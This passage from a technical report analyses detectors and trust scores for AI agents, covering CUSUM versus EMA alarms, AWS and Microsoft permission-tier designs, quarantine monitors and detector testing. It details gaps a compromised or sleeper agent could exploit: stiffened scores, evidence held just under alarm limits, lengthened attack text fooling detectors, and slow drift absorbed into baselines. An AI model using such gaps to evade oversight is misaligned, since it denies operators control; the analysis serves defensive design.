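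False alarms are a serious problem here because the flag never clears. By a separate calculation from Butt's settings, an honest party with 10% bad ratings sets off the alarm after about 240 ratings on average. Few Bitcoin traders ever received that many, but an AI agent rated on 200 actions a day would receive them in little more than a day. Raising this average (the no-change ARL) to 10,000 ratings would take a threshold of about 6.6, which a party would reach after six to seven bad ratings in a row. Someone should also be able to clear the flag after a review.

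Butt replaced 20% of the traders in each network with simulated attackers, tried eight attack strategies, and repeated each test with 10 random placements. Butt scored each method by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen attacker below a randomly chosen honest trader, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | AUC, Bitcoin-OTC | AUC, Bitcoin-Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no CUSUM with switch to asymmetric weights | 0.749 | 0.796 |
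| Ordinary EMA of the original ratings | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| CUSUM designed for continuous data | 0.562 | 0.612 |

The combined method ranked attackers better than the EMA did for all eight strategies on Bitcoin-OTC. The gain was largest for attackers who gave honest traders bad ratings (0.683 against 0.549). It was only 0.02 for on-off attackers (0.720 against 0.698), although they are the usual reason for asymmetric updating. All the differences were statistically significant.

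Butt also reports an AUC of 0.999 on real labels based on the reputations of the network's founders. This is weak evidence for the new method, because the ordinary EMA scored 0.998 and a simple mean of all ratings scored 1.000.

AUC measures ranking, and Butt argues that ranking is what matters because a person or another system will act on it. But many trust systems restrict parties automatically at a threshold. F1 is more relevant for these systems because it combines the share of attackers flagged with the share of flagged parties that are attackers. At each method's best threshold, the ordinary EMA had an F1 of 0.524 and the combined method 0.496. The switch therefore improved the overall ranking but not the best F1.

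### Matching the detector to the data

The CUSUM for continuous data did so badly because it is designed for normally distributed data, which spread smoothly around the mean, and the ratings cluster on one value. On Bitcoin-OTC, 56% of them are exactly +1, which the usual conversion to a scale from 0 to 1 turns into 0.55.

Reducing ratings to yes or no keeps most of their information and makes them fit the detector's assumptions exactly. For attackers who behave honestly 70% of the time, Butt calculates that a yes-or-no rating contains 0.033 bits of information about whether the trader is an attacker, or 86% of the 0.038 bits in the original rating.

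The most useful result for designers came from an ablation, a test in which researchers remove or swap parts of a method to see what each part contributes.

| Version, Bitcoin-OTC | AUC | Change from ordinary EMA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EMA of original ratings | 0.704 | – |
| EMA of yes-or-no ratings | 0.719 | +0.015 |
| Yes-or-no CUSUM sum alone | 0.720 | +0.016 |
| Yes-or-no ratings with asymmetric switch | 0.749 | +0.045 |
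| Original ratings with asymmetric switch | 0.610 | −0.094 |

The same switch helped with yes-or-no ratings but did harm with the original ones. On the 0-to-1 scale, a trader rated +5 and then +1 appears to fall from 0.75 to 0.55, although both ratings are favourable. Giving extra weight to bad evidence exaggerates differences like this. Anyone who adds asymmetric updating to an existing score should first check that low evidence values indicate bad conduct.

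Whether to reduce evidence to yes or no depends on how the data is spread. On simulated data with a balanced spread, the continuous CUSUM had an AUC above 0.90 against attackers who behaved honestly 70% of the time, while the yes-or-no version was close to chance. In an intermediate case, where about 70% of the data had one value, the ordinary EMA did about as well as either. Butt suggests the yes-or-no version when more than half of the observations share one value. The running example's evidence is spread around 0.90, so the detectors for continuous data suit it better.

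### When there are too few ratings

The median trader on Bitcoin-OTC has received two ratings, and Butt's CUSUM needs at least three to raise an alarm. Depending on their strategy, 19% to 59% of attackers received enough ratings for an alarm. Among these attackers, the median delay ranged from 3 ratings for on-off attackers to 18 for those who gave honest traders bad ratings.

Butt also calculated a ceiling on F1 for any method that judges each trader only by the number of good and bad ratings. With two ratings per trader, and attackers who behave honestly 70% of the time, the ceiling is 0.451. Working through the case shows why it is so low. The best rule for F1 is to flag everyone with at least one bad rating. An attacker has a 51% chance of receiving one and an honest trader a 19% chance, but there are four times as many honest traders, so about 60% of the flagged traders are honest. (Butt's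 theorem describes a stricter rule, which flags a trader only if an attack is more likely than not. With these numbers, that rule's F1 would be only about 0.16.)

Averaged over all eight strategies, the ceiling rose from 0.573 for traders with two ratings to 0.883 for those with more than ten, while the combined method rose from 0.545 to 0.672. The combined method therefore came close to the ceiling for new traders but left a lot of information unused for established ones. Butt attributes this to the EMA, which gives little weight to early ratings, and suggests weighting all ratings equally. That would help identify traders who were bad from the start but would delay the detection of those who changed.

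Tuning how fast the score changes achieves very little for a party with only two or three recorded outcomes. Collecting other evidence or giving newcomers less access works better.

Butt's simulated attackers all followed a fixed strategy. Butt acknowledges that an attacker that watched its score and held back when the score fell would be harder to detect. The 18.6% limit above is a better guide to such an attacker than the AUC figures.

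### Scores that stiffen with history

Some systems make each update smaller as a party's record grows. *SuperLocalMemory* gives this rule for its agents' trust scores:

new score = old score + δ / (1 + 0.01n)

where n is the number of earlier signals and δ is the size of the new one. A flagged piece of content has a δ of −0.03, and a verified recall (a stored memory that proved correct) has +0.015. All agents start at 1.0 and lose the right to write or delete memories below 0.3.

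A new agent reaches the cut-off after 27 flagged events. After 1,000 earlier signals, each flagged event lowers the score by only about 0.0027, and an agent with a score of 1.0 reaches the cut-off after about 290. In general, the number is about

0.26(100 + n)

so an agent with 10,000 earlier signals could have more than 2,600 events flagged before it lost its rights. An agent that deliberately builds up a good record gains most from this, and the designers list exactly that kind of sleeper agent among their threats.

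Under this rule, one flagged event lowers the score as much as two verified recalls raise it. An agent that alternates between good and bad behaviour can therefore have a third of its signals flagged without any lasting fall in its score.

The paper's evaluation uses a beta distribution with a starting score of 0.667 instead of this rule. An agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then inserted contradictory content for 100 more, and its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249. If good and bad operations had counted equally, the final score would have been about 0.50, so the evaluation must have given bad ones more weight. The reported 72% fall in trust is therefore not evidence about the published rule. The test also included only 100 good operations, too few to show how slowly the published rule responds to an agent with a long record.

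Stiffening is reasonable when estimating something that doesn't change, because each new observation should then matter less. For parties that can change, a simple fix is to cap n. If n were capped at 100, an agent would reach the cut-off after about 47 flagged events, no matter how long its record was. Another fix is to reset n to a low value whenever a separate detector raises an alarm.

### The case for slow updating

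Slow updating has advantages when ratings are noisy and parties respond to incentives. Dellarocas (2006), in *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?*, modelled an online market in which sellers decide before each sale whether to make an effort, and buyers find out only afterwards. Dellarocas compared publishing each rating immediately with updating a seller's profile every k sales with a summary of the last k ratings. If honest sellers' profit margins are high enough, updating less often can produce more honest trade.

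Wrong ratings punish honest sellers. *Research by Chrysanthos Dellarocas* (R. H. Smith School of Business) explains that sellers who expect punishment even when they behave well have less reason to behave well. Judging ratings in batches averages out some of the mistakes, but it also gives a dishonest seller more time to cheat before anyone finds out. The best batch size, k, balances these two effects.

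*Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* finds that the probability of unfair bad ratings limits how efficient such a market can be, and that the length of the published history does not change this limit. An operator may therefore gain more from correcting wrong ratings than from adjusting how ratings are averaged.

Judging ratings in batches helps a market distinguish cheating from occasional unfair ratings. Suppose 10% of an honest seller's ratings are unfairly bad, and the market suspends any seller with at least six bad ratings in a batch of 20. An honest seller fails about 1% of batches, while one who cheats on half of all sales fails 98%. If the cheating starts at a random point in a batch, the market suspends the cheating seller about 19 sales later on average.

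A CUSUM that processes every rating as it arrives detects the change sooner. Butt's version needs about 13 sales when its threshold is raised to about 4.9 for a similar false alarm rate. A system can therefore publish its scores in batches and still run its detector on every action.

Dellarocas's argument also depends on sellers weighing future profit against the gain from cheating. The owner of an AI agent may do the same when deciding how carefully to supervise it. Someone who has stolen the agent's credentials does not care about its future reputation, so a score that changes slowly gives them more time to misuse the agent without deterring them.

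## Turning alarms into restrictions, with published agent designs

An alarm protects a system only once it changes what an agent may do. Designers have to decide in advance which evidence justifies removing access at once and which justifies only asking someone to investigate. They also have to decide how a restricted agent regains access.

### The order of decisions

The first check should run before the action and ignore the trust score. When a single action can do permanent harm, a good record does not make the request safe, and evidence about the action arrives too late to prevent it. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced open-source software for controlling AI agents while they run. Microsoft says that when an agent attempts something destructive, the toolkit can block the action, send it to a person for approval, or lower the agent's trust level. Lowering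 the trust level is the weakest of these responses because it mainly affects later actions.

If an agent does something that an honest agent almost never does, such as using a revoked credential, the system should restrict it without waiting for its score to fall. Fast detectors, such as a Shewhart limit or a CUSUM tuned to large falls, sometimes raise false alarms, so their alarms should lead to restrictions that are easy to undo.

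A person has time to review a drift alarm, but not much. In the running example, a CUSUM detects the slow drift after about 82 actions, and the published score reaches 0.70 after about 209. If the agent performs 200 actions a day, a reviewer has about 15 hours to act on the alarm before the score reaches 0.70. A reviewer with a 24-hour deadline may respond too late for the early alarm to help.

| Trigger | Immediate response | How the restriction ends |
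|---|---|---|
| A request that could do permanent harm | Hold or refuse the action, whatever the score | A person approves that one action |
| An event that honest agents almost never cause | Remove write access | A person finds the cause |
| Alarm from a fast detector | Read-only access for a few minutes | Automatically, unless the alarm repeats |
| Alarm from a slow detector | Open a review with a deadline | The reviewer decides whether to restrict at all |
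| Published score crosses a boundary | Move the agent to a lower tier | The score stays above a higher boundary |

### Permission tiers and hysteresis

A permission tier is a set of rights tied to a range of scores. False alarms are less disruptive with tiers than with a single cut-off, because an honest agent that drops one tier can still do part of its work.

Suppose an agent's true mean is exactly at the threshold of 0.70 and its score is an EMA with α = 0.10. Noise pushes the score across the threshold about once every seven actions, so the agent keeps losing and regaining access. The usual fix is hysteresis, which sets a higher threshold for promotion than for demotion. If the agent needs a score of 0.75 to regain access, it waits roughly 200 actions on average.

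A restricted agent also needs some way to produce new evidence. A sample policy in Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for the toolkit, shows how a small mistake can prevent this. One rule is described as denying write operations to agents with scores below 700 out of 1,000, but its condition tests only the score, not the type of operation. If a system applied the rule to every request, a new agent, which starts at 500, could do nothing and so could never earn a higher score.

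### The AWS pattern

AWS and Microsoft have published designs that combine tiers with separate safeguards. Their documents give rules and default settings, which don't show that the designs catch compromised agents in practice.

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a score from 0 to 100 that covers an agent's last 50 actions. The score combines accuracy (25%), safety (20%), consistency (20%), compliance (20%) and efficiency (15%).

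| Tier | Score | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, audited afterwards |

If an otherwise perfect agent's safety score falls to zero, its overall score settles at 80 and the agent stays in the Trusted tier. AWS therefore sets a minimum safety score, and an agent that drops below it moves to a lower tier immediately, whatever its overall score. An agent also moves down immediately when the system detects an injection, which is text that tries to replace the agent's instructions.

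The floor stops strong results elsewhere from hiding a safety failure, but it does not remove the delay caused by the 50-action window. AWS gives no value for the floor. If it were 70 and the safety score were an ordinary mean over the window, an agent with a perfect record would fall below the floor only on its 16th consecutive action with a safety score of zero. If each action scored 60 instead, it would fall below on the 38th. Applying a second floor to each single action, as a Shewhart rule would, removes this delay for severe failures.

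AWS also says little about how far an agent moves down. A drop from Autonomous to Trusted would be too small after a compromise, because a Trusted agent can still execute and modify.

Checks before each action partly compensate for the delay. They look for known injection phrases, passwords and keys in a tool's inputs, destructive operations, unusual tool choices, unreliable confidence and missing reasoning. These checks run inside the agent's process, and AWS calls them first-pass filters. A gateway outside the process enforces the tier and hides the tools the tier forbids.

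In the gateway's rules, one prohibition overrides any number of permissions. The sample policy in Microsoft's tutorial instead applies the first rule that matches, and its first rule allows agents with scores of at least 900 to do anything, so no later prohibition applies to them. This is risky with a smoothed score, which stays high for a while after a compromise. Giving prohibitions priority, as the gateway does, avoids the problem.

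When safety falls below its floor, AWS's pattern also redeploys the last stable version of the agent. This helps if a bad update caused the failure but not if someone has stolen the agent's credentials. In an emergency, an operator can activate a single rule that denies every tool call, typically within seconds.

To be promoted, an agent must score at least 5 points above the new tier's lower limit for a whole 50-action window. If the scores of individual actions have a standard deviation of 10 points, their average over 50 actions has a standard deviation of only 1.4, so the margin prevents most switching back and forth. But if each promotion needs a new window, a perfect agent could go from Probation to Autonomous in 150 actions, less than a day's work at 200 actions a day. Its first 50 actions would only read and list, which is weak evidence of how it will behave once it can write. Microsoft's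 *Trust Score Calibration Guide* adds time-based limits, requiring at least seven days of observation before a promotion and capping gains at 50 points out of 1,000 per day.

### A collapse in one dimension of Microsoft's score

The toolkit's trust score has five dimensions. Microsoft's draft specification *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026) gives policy compliance and security posture a weight of 25% each, output quality 20%, and resource efficiency and collaboration 15% each. By default, each dimension is an EMA with α = 0.1. The tier boundaries are 300, 500, 700 and 900, and a score below 300 should trigger automatic revocation of the agent's credentials.

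If a perfect agent then commits only security violations, its total score after t of them is

750 + 250 × 0.9^t

The agent leaves the top tier after five violations. Its score then approaches 750, which is in the "trusted" tier, and the agent never comes close to revocation.

Microsoft's Rust version of the toolkit, *agentmesh 3.7.0*, uses the same α but takes an unweighted mean of the dimensions and revokes when the score is below 200. The table shows where a perfect agent's score settles when different dimensions fall to zero.

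| Dimensions that fall to zero | Specification (revokes below 300) | Rust code (revokes below 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 750 | 800 |
| Security and compliance | 500 | 600 |
| Security, compliance and output quality | 300 | 400 |
| All except collaboration | 150 | 200 |
| All five | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the agent breaks every rule and produces only rejected work, yet its score settles exactly at the specification's limit, not below it. An earlier draft specification sets the limit at "at or below" 300, so the two drafts treat this agent differently. Even when all five dimensions collapse together, revocation under the specification takes 12 bad signals in each dimension.

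The Rust code averages only the dimensions that have received a signal so far, so a good signal can lower an agent's total. For example, if an agent has a perfect score in one dimension and then receives its first good signal in another, the new dimension starts at 50 out of 100 and rises to 55. This lowers the average, and the agent's total drops from 1,000 to 775, which is below the top tier.

In the tutorial, a completed task counts as a perfect signal for both compliance and output quality, while a failed task lowers only output quality. An agent that commits one policy violation for every five tasks it completes therefore still averages about 83% on compliance. Scoring compliance only on actions that tested a policy would avoid this.

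Microsoft's documents contradict one another, so an implementer can't assume they describe one system. The calibration guide uses a formula with four parts, not five dimensions. The tutorial starts the "standard" tier at 400, and the specification starts it at 500. The tutorial therefore puts an agent scoring 450 in the default tier, but the guide would restrict it to reading and require a review within 24 hours. Under the specification's defaults, a score falls by 2 points an hour without a positive signal, so an inactive new agent would drop from 500 to below 300 in little more than four days, whereas the guide deducts nothing during the first seven days of inactivity. The safest course is to calculate a few cases by hand and compare them with what the installed version does.

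### What the separate monitors add

Because one failing dimension changes the score so little, the toolkit relies heavily on its other monitors. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), the earlier draft specification, describes a monitor that quarantines agents, blocking all their operations. By default, it does so after more than 100 tool calls in 60 seconds, 20 failed calls in a row, or 10 attempts to use a capability the agent lacks.

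These counts can react before the score moves. An agent that sends requests as fast as the toolkit's limits allow would pass 100 calls in about eight seconds. If the calls succeeded, its trust score would be rising at the time.

One success resets the failure count, so an agent can fail 95% of its calls without reaching 20 failures in a row. The count of denied capabilities has no time limit, so an honest agent that makes one mistaken request a day goes into quarantine on the tenth day. None of the three counts detects an agent that misuses its legitimate access at a normal rate.

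A fourth monitor looks for sudden shifts in behaviour. It compares the mix of actions in the last hour with the mix over the previous 30 days by calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the recent share of action type i and q_i is its past share. It raises an alert above 0.5.

If an agent that normally divides its work equally between two types of action spends an hour on only one of them, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69, and the monitor raises a false alarm. But a type of action that used to make up 10% of the agent's work can grow to 49% without an alert. The monitor is much more sensitive to types of action the agent has never used before. A single one among 30 recent actions triggers an alert, because the ratio p_i/q_i is very large when the past share, q_i, is close to zero.

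This makes the monitor useful for detecting new kinds of behaviour but poor at assessing changes in the mix of familiar ones. For an agent with varied work, its alerts should trigger a review rather than restrict access. Its 30-day baseline also keeps updating, so a slow drift can shift the baseline and go undetected.

Under the specification, the software sends each alert to functions the operator has registered and must silently ignore any errors in those functions. If the function that should restrict the agent crashes, the agent keeps its access and nobody learns of the failure. A safer design waits for confirmation that the restriction took effect and treats a missing confirmation as a failure.

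### Ending a restriction

Microsoft's documents also differ on how quarantine ends. The coordination draft specifies automatic release after 15 minutes, with the agent's counts reset to zero. The calibration guide requires a person to reinstate the agent, with a score of 300. Automatic release suits a burst of failed calls, which may come from a brief fault in a tool. It is too lenient after a suspected compromise, because a compromised agent could misbehave again after each 15-minute quarantine.

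Trust can return quickly if only the EMA controls it. An agent whose security dimension had fallen to zero would return to the top tier after nine good security signals in a row. The guide's cap of 50 points a day extends this to three days. Under the same cap, an agent at 300 needs at least eight days to return to 700.

Sato's draft requires a person to approve every increase in an agent's authority, and nobody can switch this requirement off. It divides reductions into three levels of urgency, and operators may automate only the lowest. Reductions that follow the worst events need human approval. This protects honest agents from hasty decisions, but a compromised agent keeps its formal authority until someone responds. In the meantime, rules that check the agent's scores at each request can narrow its access. The draft also forbids automated changes to authority based on the combined score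 alone.

### Stale scores and pushed signals

A service that relies on someone else's score may act on an old copy. Hood's draft recommends a maximum age for each kind of operation.

| Operation | Maximum age of the score |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching | 24 hours |
| Running a task with no outside effect | 1 hour |
| Writing or other outside effects | 5 minutes |
| Delegating elevated authority | 1 minute |
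| Payments | 30 seconds |

The draft also recommends that issuers update the scores of agents that make payments at least every five minutes. If updates are five minutes apart, a score is less than 30 seconds old only 10% of the time. If payments arrive at random moments, a service that follows the recommended 30-second limit would have to disregard the score for 90% of them, and a new score would come about two minutes later on average.

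In that situation the service can delay the payment, accept an older score, or decide without one. Deciding without a score is dangerous if the service relies on the agent's identity alone, because a compromised agent would then face a weaker check whenever its score was out of date. Hood states that a service must not use a stale score to decide authority, but leaves the alternative to local policy. The simplest solution is for issuers to update scores at least every 30 seconds, or to let services request a new score before each payment. For 1,000 agents, updating every 30 seconds means 2.88 million signed updates a day instead of 288,000.

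The 24-hour limit for reading is more questionable than it might seem, because stealing data requires only reading. An agent that reads ten records a minute could read 14,400 in that time while still using a score from before its compromise. It would be better to classify reads by the sensitivity of the data than to give them all the longest limit.

Even a fresh score lags because of smoothing. The recommended limits could also change, because the draft is one person's work in progress, has no working group backing, and expires in May 2027.

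NIST's more general zero-trust guidance distinguishes algorithms that judge each request alone from contextual ones, which also use the party's recent history. That history can reveal someone using a stolen account within its permitted role but in an unusual pattern, though the system must keep a record for every party. The guidance leaves implementers to decide how old that record can be.

A system doesn't have to wait for a score to expire if the issuer can announce a change. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending signed security events from one system to another. A related standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines events such as a revoked session or a changed credential. Sato's draft lists a CAEP signal among the events that can revoke an agent's session.

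A pushed signal can cut the delay after a decision from hours to seconds, but it doesn't speed up detection. It can also fail to arrive, so services still need an expiry time. The receiving service has to check for signals before using any stored result. In Microsoft's coordination draft, agents verify each other through an exchange called a handshake and keep the result for 15 minutes. An agent making 100 calls a minute, the most that the burst monitor allows, could make 1,500 calls in that time. The draft's routine check of a known agent compares the stored score with a threshold, however old that score is, so an agent whose score has since fallen stays trusted until something updates or revokes the stored record.

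### False reports and provoked errors

Fast demotion also lets anyone who can create bad evidence about an honest agent get that agent cut off. In the running example with α = 0.10, three false zeros in a row are enough, and one is enough under a rule that demotes after a single event.

The most useful distinction is between events that only the agent can cause and events that others can cause. If a reliable log shows data going from the agent to a forbidden address, the agent sent it. A complaint, a failed tool or a customer's message containing an injection phrase may have nothing to do with the agent's conduct. The system should still block a dangerous action that follows from such a message, but if the agent ignored the message, it is evidence about the sender.

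Limiting each reporter's influence helps too. If one reporter supplies at most 20% of an agent's evidence and the rest averages 0.90, constant false zeros from that reporter lower the long-run mean only to 0.72. The system also has to stop a reporter from sending several reports in a row, because an EMA reacts to clusters of reports.

Outages can do the same damage without an attacker. If a shared database stops responding, every agent that keeps retrying soon reaches 20 failures in a row and enters quarantine. Recording the cause of each failure would prevent this. Sato's draft recommends something similar for the dimension that falls when an agent has to undo its own decisions. A person can mark a reversal as externally caused so that it does not count.

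Another rule in the same draft penalises an agent if it stops to request urgent human oversight and nobody answers in time. The unanswered request counts as a strongly negative signal about the agent's judgement, and the draft recommends reducing the agent's authority. An agent that works at night could lose trust for asking for help, so a designer should attribute the unanswered request to staffing.

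Microsoft's identity specification spreads losses of trust between agents that have worked together. With the default settings, a severe violation takes 100 points from the offending agent and up to 15 from any agent that has interacted with it at least 100 times. After 14 such violations, an honest partner could fall from 500 to 290, below the revocation limit. The coordination draft forbids agents from passing on trust in this way, so under the two drafts together only losses of trust spread. Contact with a compromised agent is a good reason to inspect its partners, but a cap on the points an agent can lose through others would keep that contact alone from causing revocation.

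### Alarm volume for 1,000 agents

Suppose 1,000 agents behave like the one in the running example and each performs 200 actions a day. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 has an ARL of about 930 actions, so the fleet produces about 215 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 36 hours a day. If one agent is compromised each month, staff would see about 6,500 false alarms for every real one, and would probably start to dismiss alarms without reading them.

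The table compares four policies. It assumes that a person takes 12 hours on average to respond.

| Policy | Reviews per day | Honest agents restricted at any time | Harmful actions in a sudden compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict until a person responds | About 200 | About 100 | 2 |
| Restrict for 15 minutes, then release | 0 | 2 | 2 after every release |
| Restrict for 15 minutes, and hold for a person after a second alarm within 50 actions | About 10 | 7 | 4 |
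| Raise h to 8, and restrict until a person responds | About 10 | 5 | 2 |

The higher threshold looks best, since it needs no more reviews than the third policy and stops the compromised agent sooner. But these figures assume normally distributed evidence and a monitor that makes no mistakes. A single false zero adds 8.5 to the CUSUM, enough to pass either threshold. If the monitor wrongly records a zero once in 1,000 actions, the fleet gets about 200 extra alarms a day, and raising h to 8 removes hardly any of them. A short restriction followed by a second check clears most of the wrongly flagged agents without human review.

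This works only if the restriction is reversible. Read-only access for 15 minutes usually is, and so is a queue that holds an agent's writes and releases them if no second alarm follows, but a restriction that makes the agent miss a payment deadline is not. Under Microsoft's identity specification, an operator can reactivate a suspended identity but never a revoked one, so an automatic alarm should only suspend identities. AWS's pattern records the state before each action so that operators can undo some of the harm done before the alarm, which makes a slightly slower response more acceptable.

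Alarms can also arrive together. At 215 false alarms a day, the fleet averages nine an hour, and 20 in one hour would happen by chance only about once every five or six weeks. Such a cluster suggests a common cause, such as a faulty monitor, a broken tool or an attack on many agents at once. Restricting every affected agent could halt the organisation's work over a monitoring error, but ignoring the alarms could let a widespread attack continue. A reasonable compromise is to hold high-risk actions across the whole fleet, let routine work continue, and have someone check the monitor first.

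## Testing a detector against both kinds of change

The delays and false alarm rates in the earlier sections come from assumed distributions, and real evidence is usually more skewed and more repetitive. Anyone building or buying a detector should therefore test it on recorded evidence from honest agents, first with the evidence unaltered and then with known changes added.

### Matching the false alarm rate first

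Every detector compared needs the same no-change average run length (ARL) before the tester adds any attacks. This takes three batches of clean records: one to estimate the baseline, one to set the alarm limit, and one to check the resulting ARL. Splitting the records by date is safer than splitting them at random, which would put neighbouring actions from the same task into different batches.

The last batch has to be large because the relative error of a measured ARL is about one divided by the square root of the number of false alarms. An accuracy of 10% therefore takes about 100 false alarms, which is 93,000 actions for an ARL of 930 and a million for an ARL of 10,000. The first section's fleet of 500 agents would take ten days to perform a million actions.

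Calibration also has to compare the same amounts of data as the live detector. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulated a monitor for AI agents in banks that compares the average of 500 approved samples of an agent's reasoning with the average of the latest 100. They aimed to flag 5% of normal agents in the highest-risk group. When they set the limit by comparing two halves of the approved samples, 250 against 250, the monitor flagged about 90% of them, because an average of 100 samples is much noisier than an average of 250. Setting the limit by resampling 500 against 100 fixed the problem.

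Batch size also affects false alarms in live monitoring. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five common drift detectors for 30 simulated days on census data with no drift. With 50 records a day, the population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 250 records a day, it averaged less than one alarm over the 30 days. By a standard approximation, random variation alone gives a PSI of about 0.18 with 50 records and ten bins, which is close to Singh's alarm threshold of 0.2.

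Another of the five, maximum mean discrepancy, rarely raised false alarms but missed nearly all the real drifts. Singh reports that a correction for testing many features at once greatly reduced false alarms, but the counts in the detailed results are identical with and without it.

### Injecting the changes

For each test run, the tester takes a stretch of clean evidence and alters it from a chosen action onwards. For a sudden fall, the tester subtracts the same amount from every later reading, stopping at 0. For a drift, the amount subtracted grows by m per action. Both methods keep most of the skew and autocorrelation of the real record. For alternating conduct, the tester replaces a share of the readings with bad ones, scattered in some runs and clustered in others.

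A reasonable test grid for the running example has sudden falls of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50; drifts of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 per action; and bad shares of 5%, 10% and 25%. It also needs runs in which the evidence stays just inside the alarm limit, because an adversary who knew the detector would keep it there.

Runs need a fixed length, such as 1,000 actions after the change. A run with no alarm by then counts as undetected, but the median delay still includes it as more than 1,000 actions. Dropping such runs would make a detector that missed the hardest cases look faster than one that caught them late.

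Some runs should contain no change, to measure how often the detector raises an alarm by chance. With an ARL of 930, it raises at least one false alarm in about 66% of 1,000-action runs. If it raises an alarm in 70% of runs of that length with a very slow drift, it is doing little better than chance.

For each cell of the grid, the report should give four figures:

- the median delay
- the worst-case delay
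- the harm before the alarm
- the share of runs never detected

The tester measures worst-case delay by starting the change when the detector is in its least favourable state (a sum of zero for a CUSUM, an unusually high score for an EMA) and reporting the 95th-percentile delay across those runs. If a detector catches the change in every one of 300 runs, its true miss rate is probably below 1%.

### Harmless changes

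A detector that raises an alarm at every change would do well on the grid so far, so the tester should also splice in clean records from a different kind of task, a new set of tools and a new version of the underlying model.

New tools can cause a detector to raise many false alarms. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that read an agent's record of tool calls. When they replaced all the tool names with an unknown label, a simple statistical detector flagged 66% of harmless sessions instead of 19%. For a small neural network, the figure rose from under 5% to 74%. Hiding some tool names at random during training kept the network's figure between 5% and 7%.

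A model update calls for a different response from an ordinary alarm. Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that an update can make the old baseline meaningless, and they would suspend the agent until it has a new one. A test should check whether the system registers the update and measure how long the agent runs without a valid baseline.

The monitor can change as well. *Who Drifted* (2026) covers systems in which a language model judges another system's output. It uses a separate stream of "anchor" items to tell drift in the judge from drift in the system under test. In the running example, a stricter monitor could lower every agent's evidence on the same day, and the detector would wrongly attribute the drop to the agents.

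The table shows what a results sheet might look like for two detectors from the running example. Its entries are averages and noise-free figures from the earlier sections, with the harm in brackets where those sections give it. A real test would replace each entry with the four figures above.

| Change | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | Published score, α = 0.10, threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| None (mean actions between false alarms) | 930 | Practically unlimited |
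| Sudden fall to 0.85 | 38 | Never |
| Sudden fall to 0.80 | 10 | Never |
| Sudden fall to 0.60 | 3 | 11 |
| Sudden fall to 0.40 | 2 | 5 (2.5) |
| Drift of 0.01 per action | 15 (1.2) | To be measured |
| Drift of 0.001 per action | 82 (3.4) | 209 (21.9) |
| Drift of 0.0001 per action | 600 (18) | To be measured |
| Evidence held at exactly 0.85 | Never (50 per 1,000 actions) | Never (50 per 1,000 actions) |
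| Every fourth action at 0, the rest at 1 | First bad action | Never |
| Honest agent moved to harder work, mean 0.80 | False alarm about every 10 actions | No restriction |

*Actions from the start of the change to the alarm or restriction*

### Errors that make a detector look better than it is

The table's two columns can't be compared fairly because the detectors have very different false alarm rates. Most of the difference comes from where the designer set the alarm threshold, since the same EMA performs much like the CUSUM when its threshold is 0.831.

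Test sets usually contain a much higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents, and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. The share of true alerts also varied from 4% to 12% depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks, so evaluators should describe the harmless cases as carefully as the attacks.

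Only one of the eleven evaluations included attackers who adapt to the detector, and Butt's simulated traders also followed fixed strategies. Abbasi and colleagues found that their simple detectors relied heavily on the length of the text tools returned, which an attacker can influence. When they lengthened the text that carried the attack, the share of hijacked sessions flagged fell from 77% to 3%, but they did not check whether the longer attacks would still work. A tester should vary every feature an attacker controls and report the worst result alongside the average.

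Another common shortcut is to start every run with a new agent. This hides the weakness of scores that respond less to new evidence as an agent's history grows, such as *SuperLocalMemory*'s, so tests should include agents with long, clean records. A detector that updates its baseline also needs runs that span many updates, because gradual poisoning may have no visible effect in the first few.

A detection rate without a delay is of little use for judging how well a detector handles drift. In the running example, the CUSUM and the published score both eventually detect the slow drift, so both would have a detection rate of 100%, despite the large difference in harm.

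Finally, developers sometimes tune a detector on the attacks they use to test it. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), which looks for changes in an agent's persona, set its alarm thresholds on a synthetic test set of 100 prompts, half of them deviations. Accuracy measured on the same prompts would overstate how well the detector works on new ones.

The tester should hold back whole types of attack, and preferably a whole data source, because using separate runs from the same benchmark may not be enough. Abbasi and colleagues trained and tested a text classifier on AgentDojo, a public collection of tasks and attacks for AI agents, and got an AUC of 0.996. When they trained it on a different benchmark, its AUC on AgentDojo was 0.520, close to chance. Five fixed phrases appeared in nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks and in none of the harmless runs, so the classifier trained on AgentDojo had probably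 learned the phrases.

### How recent agent studies measure up

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing drift in the sense used here, where each step looks reasonable but the agent gradually leaves its assigned task. A language model describes each step in a fixed format. Predefined formulas then score how far the agent has moved from its permitted role, its goal and the available evidence, and add up these deviations over time.

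They built 248 agent runs from 80 tasks in desktop computing, financial documents and clinical records. Eighty of the runs were normal and 81 drifted from a known step onwards. In the other 87, which they call pseudo-consistent, the agent appeared to make progress but left parts of the task unfinished, relied on weak evidence or carried on after the task was complete.

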